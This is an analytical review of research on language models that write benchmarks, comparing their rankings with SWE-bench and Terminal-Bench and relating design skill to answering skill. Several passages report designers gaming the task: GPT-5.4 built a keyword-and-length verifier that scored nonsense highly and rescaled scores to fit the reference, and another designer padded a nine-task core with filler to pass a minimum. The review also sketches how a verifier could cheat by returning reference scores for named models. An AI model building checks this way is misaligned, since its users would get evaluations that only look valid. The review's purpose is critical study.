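The best result, 0.689, means that Claude Opus 4.7's benchmark ordered 31 of 45 pairs of models the same way as Terminal-Bench. This corresponds to a τ of 0.38, and *Benchmark²*, the audit by Qian and colleagues, classes anything under 0.4 as low agreement between benchmarks. The result could also be luck. The 45 pairs come from only ten models, and moving one model from the top to the bottom reverses nine of them. A random order of ten models matches at least 31 pairs about 8% of the time, so there is a better than even chance that at least one of ten random orders would do so.

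Each designer had only one run per reference, so the order of the designers could easily change in a repeat. These results therefore give little support to the paper's suggestion that the ability to build benchmarks correlates with coding and research ability.

### How predictable the rankings are

Near-ties in the reference rankings probably explain only a small part of the shortfall. Vals AI, a company that tests models, measured five of the ten candidates on SWE-bench at between 75.0% and 77.4%. With 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.7 points if their errors are independent, so SWE-bench scores can't reliably show which of the five is best. But those five models form only ten pairs. A benchmark that ordered half of those pairs correctly, and all the others, would still get 37 of 42 right, or 0.88. Near-ties would explain much more only if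 most of the remaining pairs were also very close.

Simpler methods have also done better, though on other sets of models. Song and colleagues used existing tasks rather than writing new ones. They took the scores of 14 models on 19 cheap benchmarks, picked the 100 items whose results best predicted an expensive benchmark, and fitted a regression to them. They then left out one model at a time and predicted how it would compare with the rest. These predictions were right 78.5% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 84.4% of the time on average across four expensive benchmarks.

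In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predicted benchmark scores without running any tasks. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of them, and filled in the missing ones from the pattern in the rest. The completed tables ranked 83.8% of model pairs correctly. For pairs at least five points apart, this rose to 92.1%, since a small error in a predicted score rarely reverses a large gap.

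Both methods had advantages over the designers. Song and colleagues could fit their regression to 13 models at a time, while the designers had seven. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also covered a wider range of models, which is easier to rank. Even so, a designer does not yet save its user any work if its new tasks predict the ranking less well than publicly available scores do.

### Overfitting to the visible models

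Some designers seemed to be doing very well during construction but did worse on the fresh answers. The table compares the highest visible accuracy reported for a saved version during construction with the result for the same seven models after submission.

| Designer and reference | During construction | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Terminal-Bench | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SWE-bench | 0.90 | 0.55 |
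| Claude Opus 4.7, SWE-bench | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| GLM-5.2, SWE-bench | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Terminal-Bench | 0.29 | 0.57 |

The first four fell sharply. The last rose, although the designer had spent almost seven more hours on it without saving any improvement. The figures the designers used to guide their work were evidently poor predictors of how their benchmarks would perform.

This is overfitting, which means adjusting something so closely to a few observations that it matches their random quirks. The seven visible models form only 20 or 21 usable pairs, and each revision is another chance to match them by luck. GLM-5.2, for example, combined program tests, a judge's opinion and checks on the structure of the code into one score, and tried seven ways of weighting them. It chose a mixture with an accuracy of 0.75 over several with 0.70, a difference of one pair out of 20.

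Held-out models are a harder test, particularly if they are stronger than the visible ones, as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 probably are. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* compared 11 methods for predicting full benchmark scores from a few items, and all of them were much less accurate on models stronger than those used to fit them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's SWE-bench proxy got 14 of 20 visible pairs right but only 3 of the 22 that involved a held-out model. That is far below chance, but all 22 pairs depend on where the benchmark placed three models.

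### Nine tasks that did the work

DeepSeek-V4-Flash began its SWE-bench proxy with 60 tasks and a visible accuracy of 0.60. It found that every visible model got full marks on many of these tasks, then gathered a larger pool and picked nine on which the models' results agreed with the reference scores.

The system rejected this version because a submission needs at least 40 tasks. The designer then added 31 tasks on which, by its own account, all the visible models scored the same. These met the minimum without affecting the ranking, which now had a visible accuracy of 0.90. In the next round, the designer identified the narrow core of nine tasks as a weakness and tried broader sets, but agreement fell, so it kept the nine. It later submitted a 50-task version that also scored 0.90.

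On fresh answers from the same seven models, accuracy fell to 0.55. This can happen easily. Seven models can finish in 5,040 different orders, while even a pool of 60 tasks contains about 15 billion sets of nine, so some sets will probably reproduce the desired order even if their tasks have little to do with software engineering. Also, if a model passes each of nine tasks half the time, its total will typically vary by one or two tasks between attempts, enough to reorder models with similar scores. The paper treats overfitting as a plausible cause, but one run isn't enough to distinguish it from variation in the answers or the grading.

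### A verifier that rewarded keywords

GPT-5.4's verifier for its SWE-bench proxy graded answers by their length and by whether they contained certain keywords and signs of code or tests. It never ran any code. While building the proxy, GPT-5.4 adjusted the penalties for long answers until the order of the visible models improved, then rescaled the scores so that their mean and standard deviation matched the reference. Such rescaling can give any benchmark a bias near zero and a spread near 1 on the visible models, but it adds no information about them.

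The researchers tested the verifier with deliberate nonsense: each task's keywords, a function that does nothing, some words about testing, and padding. These answers received high scores.

Part of the apparent ranking came from how GPT-5.4 collected the answers. Its script replaced an old answer only if the new one was at least as long, and some of the saved answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash were incomplete, including one that broke off in the middle of a condition. Once the researchers collected complete answers, Gemini's average rose towards the other models' averages, and much of the gap between the models disappeared.

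GPT-5.4's Terminal-Bench proxy had a cruder fault. One task asked for a function that merges overlapping intervals, such as 1–3 and 2–4. The task came with a sensible description of a correct answer, but the verifier contained no rule for grading it and gave every nonempty answer 0.1. All ten models received 0.1. A code-review task had the same problem. (The paper lists this benchmark with 50 tasks in one place and 43 in another, so the faulty version may not be exactly the one behind the published score.)

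GPT-5.4 nevertheless has the highest pairwise accuracy of the five designers on SWE-bench. A team that looked only at pairwise accuracy would choose GPT-5.4, even though its verifier accepts non-solutions.

### Repaired keys and stale judgments

Claude Opus 4.7's work on SWE-bench looks more like a careful engineer's. Its first 50 tasks had a visible accuracy of 0.35, and it found that all the visible models got full marks on 42 of them. Making the tasks stricter increased the spread but left accuracy at 0.35. It then replaced several puzzles with debugging problems, added hidden tests for unusual inputs, and corrected its own wrong answer keys. Some of these keys expected a Python tuple, but JSON had turned it into a list, so the verifier had been failing correct programs.

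By the fourth round, accuracy was 0.55. In the sixth, Claude added a judge that could take marks off programs that had passed the tests, and accuracy reached 0.65. After eight rounds and about ten hours, it was 0.80. Two more rounds of changes made things worse, and Claude went back to the earlier version.

Reusing the judge's verdicts to avoid repeat calls introduced a new fault. The verifier stored each verdict under the task and the model's name, but didn't check whether a new answer matched the one that had been judged. When the researchers collected fresh answers, some visible models therefore lost marks for mistakes in their old ones. The held-out models had no stored verdicts, so they couldn't lose marks this way.

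This may have inflated the benchmark's accuracy. If the held-out models rank high on SWE-bench, exempting them from penalties would move them towards the right ranks for the wrong reason. The published figures are consistent with this. The benchmark got 10 of 20 pairs of visible models right and 15 of 19 pairs of a visible and a held-out model. It gave the three held-out models identical scores, so all three pairs among them counted as wrong. Running the judge again on every fresh answer would show how much of the 0.595 accuracy came from the stored verdicts.

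The fault was possible because the system gives the verifier the name of the model that wrote each answer. A dishonest designer could write a verifier that ignores the answer and returns the reference score for whichever of the seven models is named. Its visible accuracy would be perfect, even on fresh answers. The visible accuracies in the table are low, so probably no designer did this, but removing the names would be an easy safeguard.

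Some designers could get information about the held-out models. Claude Opus 4.7 was both a designer and one of the three held-out models, so it could find out what it was able to solve by attempting its own tasks. In GPT-5.4's SWE-bench run, requests labelled Kimi K2.5 went to Kimi K2.6, so the designer was querying a held-out model.

### Is agreement with an old benchmark good design?

Scoring designers by a reference ranking assumes that the ranking is right. SWE-bench Verified is a questionable reference, because OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it eight months before the study, citing the broken tests and leaked solutions described earlier. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, a task on the Django software, required a setting called `edit_only` that was missing from the task description. The model's reasoning showed that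 it remembered the setting from Django's release notes.

If memory of this kind has lifted a weaker model above a stronger one in the reference, a new benchmark loses credit for that pair by ranking them correctly. A designer can therefore get a perfect score only by copying the reference's errors. It may also lose points for writing tasks that test an important part of programming that SWE-bench covers poorly.

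Reference benchmarks also change. The Terminal-Bench team (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 to produce version 2.1. Nine had relied on outside software that changed after the benchmark's release, and eight gave some valid solutions too little time or computing power. In another, the instructions asked for a query in one database language while the tests expected a different one. For version 4.0, the team fixed 19 more tasks and removed eight.

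Broken tasks don't always spoil a ranking, which answers part of this objection. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on Terminal-Bench before and after the repairs. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958. Agents with close scores could still be in the wrong order, and memorized answers could still distort the ranking because they help some models more than others. But if the reference is this stable, its flaws can't explain why a designer gets half of all pairs wrong.

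A reference ranking is also an outside standard, which most measures of design ability lack. In BenchBench, discrimination depends on how the panel did on the designer's own questions. In LivingArena, three judges decide which questions count. A designer can't raise its agreement with SWE-bench by persuading a judge or writing impossible tasks. GPT-5.4's keyword verifier would have looked respectable judging by the accuracy visible during construction, but the comparison with fresh answers helped expose it.

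A cheap benchmark can agree closely with an expensive one without testing the same skill, so high agreement is weaker evidence than low agreement. SWE-bench Verified contains only text, yet 65 of the 100 items that Song and colleagues selected to predict its scores involved images, such as visual puzzles. They explain that these items separated the leading models most sharply. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two underlying factors account for more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks the models have in common. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so a test of almost any demanding skill may agree fairly well with a coding benchmark. A designer could match the SWE-bench ranking without testing software repair at all, but the match would break down once a developer improved one skill and not the other.

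The choice of reference benchmark also matters. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks of similar abilities can rank models differently. *EvalBuilder* has scores for the same ten models on both SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. The agreement between those two rankings would be a useful point of comparison, but the paper doesn't report it.

A fairer test would count only pairs with a clear gap on the reference, use several references, run each designer more than once, and compare the designers with a prediction from public scores. If a new benchmark still disagreed with the references, experts could read the tasks and answers responsible. This would cost more than automatic scoring, but it would let a designer get credit for a correct result that contradicts the references.

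## Do good answerers make good designers?

Models that answer questions well also tend to write good ones, but the two abilities are only loosely related. Zheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of about 0.37 between them, and Chen and colleagues report 0.758 for LivingArena. The published ratings from MathDuels, a mathematics tournament, imply about 0.59. These figures come from 6, 10 and 19 entries, and each study scores design differently.

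### A duel in mathematics

In 1535 the mathematicians Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior set each other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) held the same kind of contest between language models. It had 19 entries from 15 models, because four models entered twice, at high and at low reasoning effort. Each entry wrote 30 problems, five in each of six areas of mathematics, and tried to solve the other entries' problems.

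A designer produces a problem in three stages:

1. It writes a prompt for creating a hard problem in the given area.
2. It follows its own prompt and writes a problem whose answer is a single mathematical expression.
3. It rewrites the problem to make it harder, sometimes more than once.

The design procedure greatly affects how often answerers fail. When the four strongest designers wrote problems from a single direct prompt, answerers failed 5.1% of their attempts. The rate rose to 9.5% when the designers wrote their own prompts first, and to 25.0% when they also hardened the problems.

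A program compares each answer with the designer's key. If any answer doesn't match, GPT-5.4 reviews the problem, the key and the competing answers with their reasoning. It judges whether the problem has a single well-defined solution and picks the correct answer, which may replace the designer's key. It rejected only 11 of the 570 problems.

Xu and colleagues repeated this step on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, and the two judges agreed on whether to keep a problem 97.5% of the time. This is only slightly higher than the 96% agreement expected if each judge threw out 2% of problems at random. Their 99.4% agreement on the correct answer is better evidence of consistency.

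### The Rasch model

MathDuels turns the 10,062 passes and failures into ratings with the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, in which the chance of a pass depends only on the answerer's ability s minus the problem's difficulty d:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − d)))

A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most likely. It applies a small penalty for extreme difficulties, because otherwise a problem that everyone solved would get a difficulty of minus infinity. Only the differences between ratings matter, so the researchers fixed one answerer, Grok 4.1 Fast, at 1500 points. They scaled the ratings so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. An answerer rated 1900 should therefore solve a problem rated 1500 about 91% of the time.

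A designer's rating is the average difficulty D of its valid problems:

R = (1/|P|) · Σ D(p), summed over the problems p in P

If the designer got a problem wrong, that problem counts for no more than the average of the problems it got right. This limits how much a designer can gain from hard problems that it can't solve.

The rating rewards designers for writing difficult problems, but not for how well those problems separate strong answerers from weak ones. Suppose nine of 18 answerers fail each of two problems. The nine weakest fail the first, and a random mixture fails the second. The Rasch model assumes that all problems separate answerers equally well, so it gives both problems the same difficulty and both designers the same credit. About 39% of the valid problems were useless for comparing models because every answerer solved them.

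### Where the two ratings part

The table shows eight of the 19 entries, with each one's rank in brackets.

| Entry | Answering | Designing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 2268 (1) | 1473 (2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2214 (2) | 1624 (1) |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 2047 (3) | 1427 (3) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 2043 (4) | 1307 (6) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1972 (5) | 1123 (13) |
| Grok 4.20, high effort | 1950 (7) | 1020 (19) |
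| Grok 4.1 Fast, high effort | 1500 (18) | 1169 (11) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 1264 (19) | 1226 (8) |

The same three entries rank highest at both answering and designing problems. Lower down, Grok 4.20 answers well but writes the easiest problems, and Gemini 3 Flash at low effort does the reverse. Xu and colleagues call the two abilities "partially decoupled" but don't give a correlation. The squared rank differences across all 19 entries add up to 462, which gives a Spearman's ρ of 0.59. Grok 4.20 and the low-effort Gemini 3 Flash account for more than half of that sum, and without them ρ would be 0.79.

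Two of the problems suggest what Grok 4.20 was missing. Grok 4.20 asked for the degree of a field extension. The answer follows directly from standard formulas, and every model solved the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked how many groups of order 2024 meet an unusual condition. Fewer than half of the models solved it, because they first had to work out what the condition implied.

Advanced material didn't necessarily make a problem hard. GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem that relied on advanced theory, and nearly all the models solved it. Far more failed its two-sentence question about coloring the corners of a 12-sided polygon. To write a problem like the second one, a designer has to know which step an answerer will miss, and being good at solving problems may not help it predict that.

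### Two smaller contests

In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) had eight models take turns writing a question with an answer key. The other seven answered it, and the models graded one another's answers but never their own. The team ran five rounds in mathematics and five in programming.

In programming, graders gave each answer up to 100 points, so the average score on a model's questions shows how hard they were. In mathematics, graders only ranked the answers to each question, which can't show whether the question was hard. OpenAI's o3-mini did well on the other models' programming questions, but its own were among the easiest in the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well at both answering and designing questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are decoupled.

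The evidence for this is thin. Each model wrote one question per round, so the finding that o3-mini is a weak designer rests on five programming questions. Its scores as an answerer may also be slightly inflated, because o3-mini and the other two OpenAI models gave one another's answers nine points more on average than they gave answers from other developers' models. Better answers could account for some of that gap.

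One of the mathematics questions shows that a designer can add more than knowledge of the subject, in this case by disguising a familiar series. The nth term is −1/nˢ if the base-3 digits of n add up to an odd number, and +1/nˢ if they add up to an even number. The task is to find the value at s = 0, where the sum doesn't converge and the formula has to be extended. All powers of 3 are odd, so the digit sum is odd exactly when n is odd. The series is therefore the familiar −1 + 1/2ˢ − 1/3ˢ + …, whose value at s = 0 is −1/2. Most of the models got the question wrong. DeepSeek-R1 wrongly treated the series as another well-known type and used a method that doesn't apply.

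In Krishnan's informal benchmark-writing contest on Strange Loop Canon, only GPT-5.2 succeeded, with its packet of travel expenses. GPT-5.4 was the best at solving the other models' tasks, but its policy scenarios often turned into simple checklists. GPT-5.5's weaker tasks depended too much on exact output formats or hidden labels, so an answerer could understand everything and still fail. Claude Opus wrote clean puzzles that were easy to solve. Gemini 3.5 Flash was a better designer than Claude Opus 4.6 but a worse answerer.

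Krishnan sees a clear divide between answering benchmarks and designing them. But the post gives no scores and compares only a handful of models, with one winner, so a second run could easily turn out differently.

### How precise the correlations are

The intervals in this table use the standard approximation, which treats the entries as independent.

| Study | Entries | Sum of squared rank differences | ρ | 95% interval |
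|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchBench | 6 | 22 | 0.37 | −0.6 to 0.9 |
| MathDuels | 19 | 462 | 0.59 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| LivingArena | 10 | 40 | 0.76 | 0.2 to 0.9 |

Zheng and colleagues interpret the correlation of 0.37 as a sign that design is a distinct ability. But six models can be ranked in 720 orders, and 179 of those would give a correlation at least as high, so a random ranking would do as well about one time in four. With six models, a correlation must be about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level (two-sided). The BenchBench figure is compatible with both no relation and a very strong one.

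LivingArena's correlation of 0.758 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the estimate is no more precise than the others. All three intervals include 0.6, so the studies don't contradict each other. Estimating a correlation of 0.6 to within 0.1 would take about 160 independent models.

LivingArena's figure is also biased upward, because models don't answer their own questions. Flash-Lite is the weakest answerer, so its opponents are stronger on average than GPT-5.5's. Going by the published accuracies, Flash-Lite's opponents failed about 9% of the questions they received, and GPT-5.5's failed about 13%. Better answerers would therefore score more hits even if all ten models wrote equally good questions. The correlation with answering is 0.61 when designers are ranked by hits alone, and it falls to roughly 0.52 when each hit rate is divided by the average failure rate of the designer's opponents.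 *League of LLMs* has the same bias. MathDuels largely avoids it, because the Rasch model accounts for who attempted each problem.

The source of the answering scores also matters. LivingArena's answering scores come from the same tournament as its design scores, with the same judges and settings. Chen and colleagues list the models' standings on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Those standings correlate with the design ranking at only 0.12. For the six models with published scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the correlation with design is 0.26.

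LivingArena's own answering ranking agrees with these outside measures just as poorly (0.16 and 0.03), so the design ranking's poor agreement with them doesn't mean that design is a separate ability.

### What each study counts as good design

| Study | A good designer writes questions that… | If the designer's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BenchBench | separate strong from weak answerers, with few broken items | The filter should remove the item, which counts against the designer |
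| MathDuels | other models fail | The judge corrects it, and the designer keeps limited credit |
| *League of LLMs* | other models answer poorly | Graders may disregard it (human checkers found no faulty questions) |
| LivingArena | expose an opponent's failures | The judges should reject the question, and the designer loses a point |
| Ask-E | exactly one of two answerers passes | Nothing happens, because another model supplies the key |
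| EvalBuilder | rank models as an expensive benchmark does | The designer loses only if the ranking gets worse |
| Krishnan's contest | leading models fail but could solve | An unsolvable task doesn't count |

The right-hand column may matter as much as the middle one. In MathDuels, Kimi K2.5 wrote a problem about how many subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 contain no two numbers that differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Its answer key was 199, but the correct answer is 98. The judge corrected the key, and the problem stayed in the contest. In LivingArena, Kimi would probably have lost a point for the same mistake.

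A designer that loses points for wrong keys is partly taking an answering test, which should raise the correlation. LivingArena's results are consistent with this. Ranking its designers by how rarely the judges rejected their questions gives a correlation of 0.73 with answering, compared with 0.61 for hits alone. The difference in rules may also help explain why Claude Opus 4.6 came sixth of 19 as a designer in MathDuels and last of ten in LivingArena, where the judges rejected 30% of its questions. (LivingArena also covers many subjects besides mathematics.)

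A score based on discrimination depends less on the designer being right. A designer could know every answer and still write questions that every answerer gets right. This may be why BenchBench has the lowest correlation of the three, although six models are too few to establish this. The subject and language also matter. BenchBench's designer rankings for English and Chinese computer science correlate at only 0.09, so no single ranking of answerers could correlate above 0.74 with both.

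Pratt and colleagues report that success at Ask-E correlates with general ability, and *EvalBuilder* suggests a similar link with coding and research skill. Neither study gives a correlation coefficient, and each tested only five designers. EvalBuilder's results are also near chance, so they show little design ability that could be correlated with other skills.

### The mix of models and their reasoning settings

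A correlation tends to be higher when the models differ widely. In MathDuels, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort take the top three places in both answering and designing. Among the other 16 entries, the correlation between the two is only 0.32. Someone choosing between middling models would learn little about their design ability from their answering scores.

Higher reasoning effort also improved both abilities in all four models that MathDuels tested at two effort levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 417 points as an answerer and 416 as a designer. GPT-5.4 mini gained 354 as an answerer and 127 as a designer.

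The correlation between answering and designing can depend on the effort settings used for the same models. MathDuels includes 15 models, four of which entered at both high and low effort. If each model counts once, ρ is 0.65 with the high-effort versions of those four and 0.39 with the low-effort versions. Most of the drop comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which at low effort falls to last place as an answerer but stays fifth as a designer.

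GPT-5.2 is the clearest example of a model whose rank depends on the test. With high reasoning effort, it came third in both roles in MathDuels, and it was the only winner of Krishnan's contest. In LivingArena, it came seventh of ten as a designer and ninth as an answerer, but it ran with reasoning switched off, which probably lowered both results. LivingArena also ran Flash-Lite with minimal reasoning, but the overall correlation is still 0.74 without these two models.

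### One ability, two, or a shared core

There are three ways to read these results.

**One general ability, measured noisily.** Random error in either score pulls a correlation towards zero:

observed ρ ≈ true ρ × √(reliability of design score × reliability of answering score)

Reliability is how well a score correlates with a repeat of the same measurement. If it is 0.5 for design scores and 0.9 for answering scores, the two will correlate at only about 0.67 even if they measure exactly the same ability. None of the three published figures rules out that possibility.

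But some of the exceptions are too large to be sampling error. In LivingArena, Claude Opus 4.6 had a rejection rate of 30%, which chance would move by only about five points either way, while DeepSeek V4 Flash had a rate of 13%. Their answering scores were much closer, with Opus getting 91% of its opponents' questions right and DeepSeek 98%. To support the idea that designing and answering are a single ability, researchers would have to score each designer on several independent sets of questions and find a correlation with answering close to 1 after correcting for noise.

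If answering questions and designing benchmarks were separate abilities, the correlation between them should be near zero in a large and varied group of models, and a change that improves answering shouldn't reliably improve design. The results from MathDuels and LivingArena make this unlikely, and so do the results from changing the reasoning settings. All four designers improved with extra reasoning, which would happen only one time in 16 if it had no effect on design.

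**Answering and designing share a core of skills, but design also requires its own.** Writing a sound question usually involves solving it, so the two skills should overlap somewhat. Pratt and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, only as a designer. It earned a full point whenever exactly one of two weaker models solved its question, and was never rewarded for its own answers. They compared it with the original model on four mathematics benchmarks, by average accuracy and by whether at least one of eight attempts was correct. Six of the eight results improved, one stayed the same and one fell.

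The gains are small. Average accuracy on the largest benchmark, which has 400 problems, rose from 43.9% to 44.9%. The experiment also lacked a comparison with a model trained on an unrelated reward, which might have improved as much. The designer was instructed to draft solutions along with its questions, so it was also practicing answering. Even so, this is the only experiment of the group that changes one ability and then measures the other.

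The evidence for skills specific to design is more scattered. All four Gemini entries in MathDuels rank higher as designers than as answerers, and so do all three in LivingArena. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks lower as a designer in both. If design scores were just answering scores plus noise, these differences shouldn't repeat across studies. But the Gemini models are related, and two of the seven entries ranked last as answerers, so they couldn't have ranked lower as designers. The pattern was also noticed only in hindsight, so it needs to be tested on new models.

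A better test would separate design skill from answering ability. *QuestBench* (2025) does this for a related skill, choosing which question to ask when a reasoning problem lacks a necessary fact. One of its analyses keeps only the problems that a model can solve once it has the missing fact, so the remaining failures come from asking the wrong question. Researchers could adapt this by giving every designer the same pool of problems with checked answers and asking it to pick the 30 that would best separate the models in an unfamiliar panel. If designers with equal answering scores still differed, and the same ones did well with a new pool and a new panel, that would be evidence of a skill particular to design. If the differences disappeared, most of what these studies call design ability would probably be the ability to get the answers right.

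## Must a designer be more capable than the models it tests?

Good answerers tend to be good designers, and Pratt and colleagues go further. They argue that a model must be more capable than the answerers to write questions pitched at their level. This is their main reason for building Ask-E, and the argument has three steps:

1. To write a question that one answerer passes and another fails, a designer has to know how hard the question is.
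2. Knowing how hard it is "requires understanding the path to its solution".
3. A designer that reliably hits the gap between two answerers therefore has abilities beyond the level it is aiming at.

It takes no skill to find a question that everyone fails. P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly, is still open, so a designer that has never studied it can safely predict that an answerer will fail to settle it. The Riemann hypothesis was another example until November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude. Before then, mathematicians knew that it was beyond them without knowing what a proof would involve.

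### Why weaker models could grade stronger ones

When a model writes a benchmark in the usual way, it also writes the answer key. Pratt and colleagues argue that the model must then be at least as capable as the models it tests, so nothing could test the strongest model. In Ask-E, the model under test designs the question, and the other models only have to answer it. The model that supplies the answer key has to be about as good as the answerers, but it can be weaker than the designer.

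Pratt and colleagues compare designing a benchmark to setting an exam. A teacher who wants a question of medium difficulty could solve it and count how many students got it right. The teacher could also check, without solving it, whether part of the class agreed on one answer while the rest gave scattered ones. The second method is less reliable, since students can agree on a wrong answer.

A designer doesn't have to be more capable than every model it tests, even if it has to solve its own questions. A question separates two models when one solves it and the other fails, so the designer only needs to be better than the one that fails. A middling model could write questions that separate a weak model from a strong one.

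Ask-E's records could show whether a designer can succeed without even that advantage. One designer was Qwen3.5-4B, and Pratt and colleagues class 12 of the 20 answerers as no better than it at mathematics. The other eight are probably stronger. They form 28 pairs, or 280 sessions, and frequent success in those sessions would count against the argument. Qwen3.5-4B's overall success rate of 27% doesn't show how it did with those pairs, because its successes could all have come from pairs among the other 12 answerers, which make up 35% of all sessions. The paper breaks down results by pair only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Pratt and colleagues have released session records.

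### Starting from the answer

A designer can avoid solving a question by choosing the answer first. For example, it can multiply the primes 1,009 and 2,003 to get 2,021,027, and ask for the two prime factors of that number. The designer does one multiplication, while an answerer that tries the primes in order has to test 169 of them to find one that divides the number.

The answer key is certain because a number has only one set of prime factors, but the designer has to start from real primes. For example, 1,007 looks prime but is 19 × 53, so using it would leave the question without a valid answer.

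Longer primes make the question much harder to answer but only slightly harder to write:

| Digits in each prime | Single-digit multiplications needed to write the question | Most primes an answerer might have to try |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,229 |
| 8 | 64 | 5,761,455 |

There are better ways to factor a number than trying every prime, but multiplying is still far easier.

A designer can also adjust the length of the primes to find a question that only one of two answerers passes, without factoring anything itself. Suppose one can handle primes of up to three digits and the other up to five. The designer tries a length, then makes the primes longer if both answerers pass or shorter if both fail. By halving the range each time, it could search 31 lengths with Ask-E's four probing questions and final question. This works only if there is a length at which exactly one answerer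 passes.

Other problems can be posed in reverse too. *CoDiQ* (2026), which presents a method for making questions harder, recommends asking for an input that produces a given result. One of its examples asks for a network with a certain shortest route and a certain minimum total length of links connecting all the points. A designer could draw any network, measure both quantities with standard programs, and ask for a network with the same measurements.

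Reversing a problem doesn't always make it harder. Finding what to add to 17 to get 42 is about as easy as computing 17 + 25. In *ReverseMath* (2026), models' scores rose on some sets of reversed mathematics problems and fell on others. A designer who starts from the answer can get a reliable answer key, but still needs a way to control the difficulty.

### Building a long problem from easy steps

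A designer can also build up a problem one easy step at a time until it struggles to solve the result. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, had GPT-4o mini do this with school word problems. If the answer to a problem is that Jack has 4 pens, the model adds that Jill has three times as many as Jack and asks for Jill's total, without stating how many Jack has. Two other models check each new step in isolation, and a finished problem can have up to eight steps.

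The designer handles one step at a time, but a model answering the question has to get the whole chain right, and small error rates compound. A model that is right on 92% of steps will get eight in a row right only about half the time, if its errors are independent.

GPT-4o mini, which wrote the problems, scored 48.4% on the 500 finished ones, while the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 65.4%. Much of the gap between GPT-4o mini and the better models may come from filtering, so this is not a clear case of a weaker designer testing stronger models. Patel and colleagues had discarded about three quarters of the problems that GPT-4o mini could solve. The published counts imply that it solved roughly 80% to 90% of the problems before this filter.

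The stepwise method still made a difference. Patel and colleagues also asked for harder problems directly and filtered out the same proportion. Three leading models scored 83% to 89% on these problems, compared with 60% to 65% on the stepwise ones, and 34 of the 100 directly requested problems contained errors.

### Finding the difficulty by trial and error

A designer can find out how hard a question is by trying it on the models being tested, instead of judging the difficulty itself. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) describes a system that rewrites programming problems and searches for the version that the most models on a panel fail. Each problem already has a reference solution and tests, and a check rejects rewrites that change the answer or make the problem unsolvable. The rewriting model doesn't have to solve the problem or predict which models will fail.

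A similar strategy could do well in Ask-E. A designer could try four questions from a fixed collection and repeat one that splits the pair. When Gemini wrote questions without probing, they split a pair 16.3% of the time, mostly when the pair included a very weak answerer. If the chance of a split were the same for every pair, at least one of four questions would split the pair in 1 − 0.837⁴, or 51%, of sessions. If all the splits came from a third of the pairs, the figure would be about 31%.

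If the repeated question then worked four times out of five, this designer would succeed in roughly 25% to 41% of sessions, compared with 25% to 45% for Ask-E's actual designers. The calculation is rough, and Gemini's questions are better than a random collection might be, but it shows that Ask-E needs a comparison with a program that only repeats what worked. Comparing Gemini's results with and without probing isn't enough to determine how much of the benefit came from understanding the answers.

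### SKATE

*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, August 2025) introduced a tournament in which models write short Python programs and ask each other what the programs print. The system runs each program to get the correct answer, so the designer doesn't have to know it.

One program from the experiments numbers the letters of "hello" from 0 to 4 and adds up the positions of letters whose character code is above 108. The codes are 104, 101, 108, 108 and 111, so only the "o" counts and the program prints 4. A model that treats "above" as "at least" would also count both l's and answer 9.

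The game has 50 rounds, each with three stages:

1. Every model writes a program and nine wrong answers, with up to three attempts. The program must run without errors and differ enough from that model's earlier ones.
2. Every model answers all the questions, including its own. It chooses among the correct answer and three of the nine wrong ones.
3. The system repeats each question with different options in a different order, until it has a stable estimate of how often the model is right.

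The estimate counts as stable when its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/N), is below 0.05, where p is the share of correct answers and N is the number of attempts. A model that is right half the time needs more than 100 attempts, and one that is right 90% of the time needs more than 36.

Gould and colleagues turn the results into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating players of competitive games. It represents each model's skill as a mean and an uncertainty, which start at 25 and 8.3. On each question, the system compares every pair of models. The model with the higher p wins, but a difference below 0.05 counts as a draw. In an alternative version, a model passes if its p is above 0.55, and a model wins only if it passes and the other fails.

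These ratings measure how well models answer questions. The instructions tell designers to write questions that they can answer and their opponents can't, but a question helps its designer's rating only if the designer answers it better than the other models do. Gould and colleagues measure design separately, as 1 minus the other models' average p on a designer's questions, which rewards only difficulty.

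### Weaker designers, stronger answerers

To test whether weak models can evaluate stronger ones, Gould and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5 write questions as part of a game. They then gave the questions to Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which had not written any. The questions distinguished between the two Sonnet models, and the ranking hardly changed when the Sonnet models also wrote questions.

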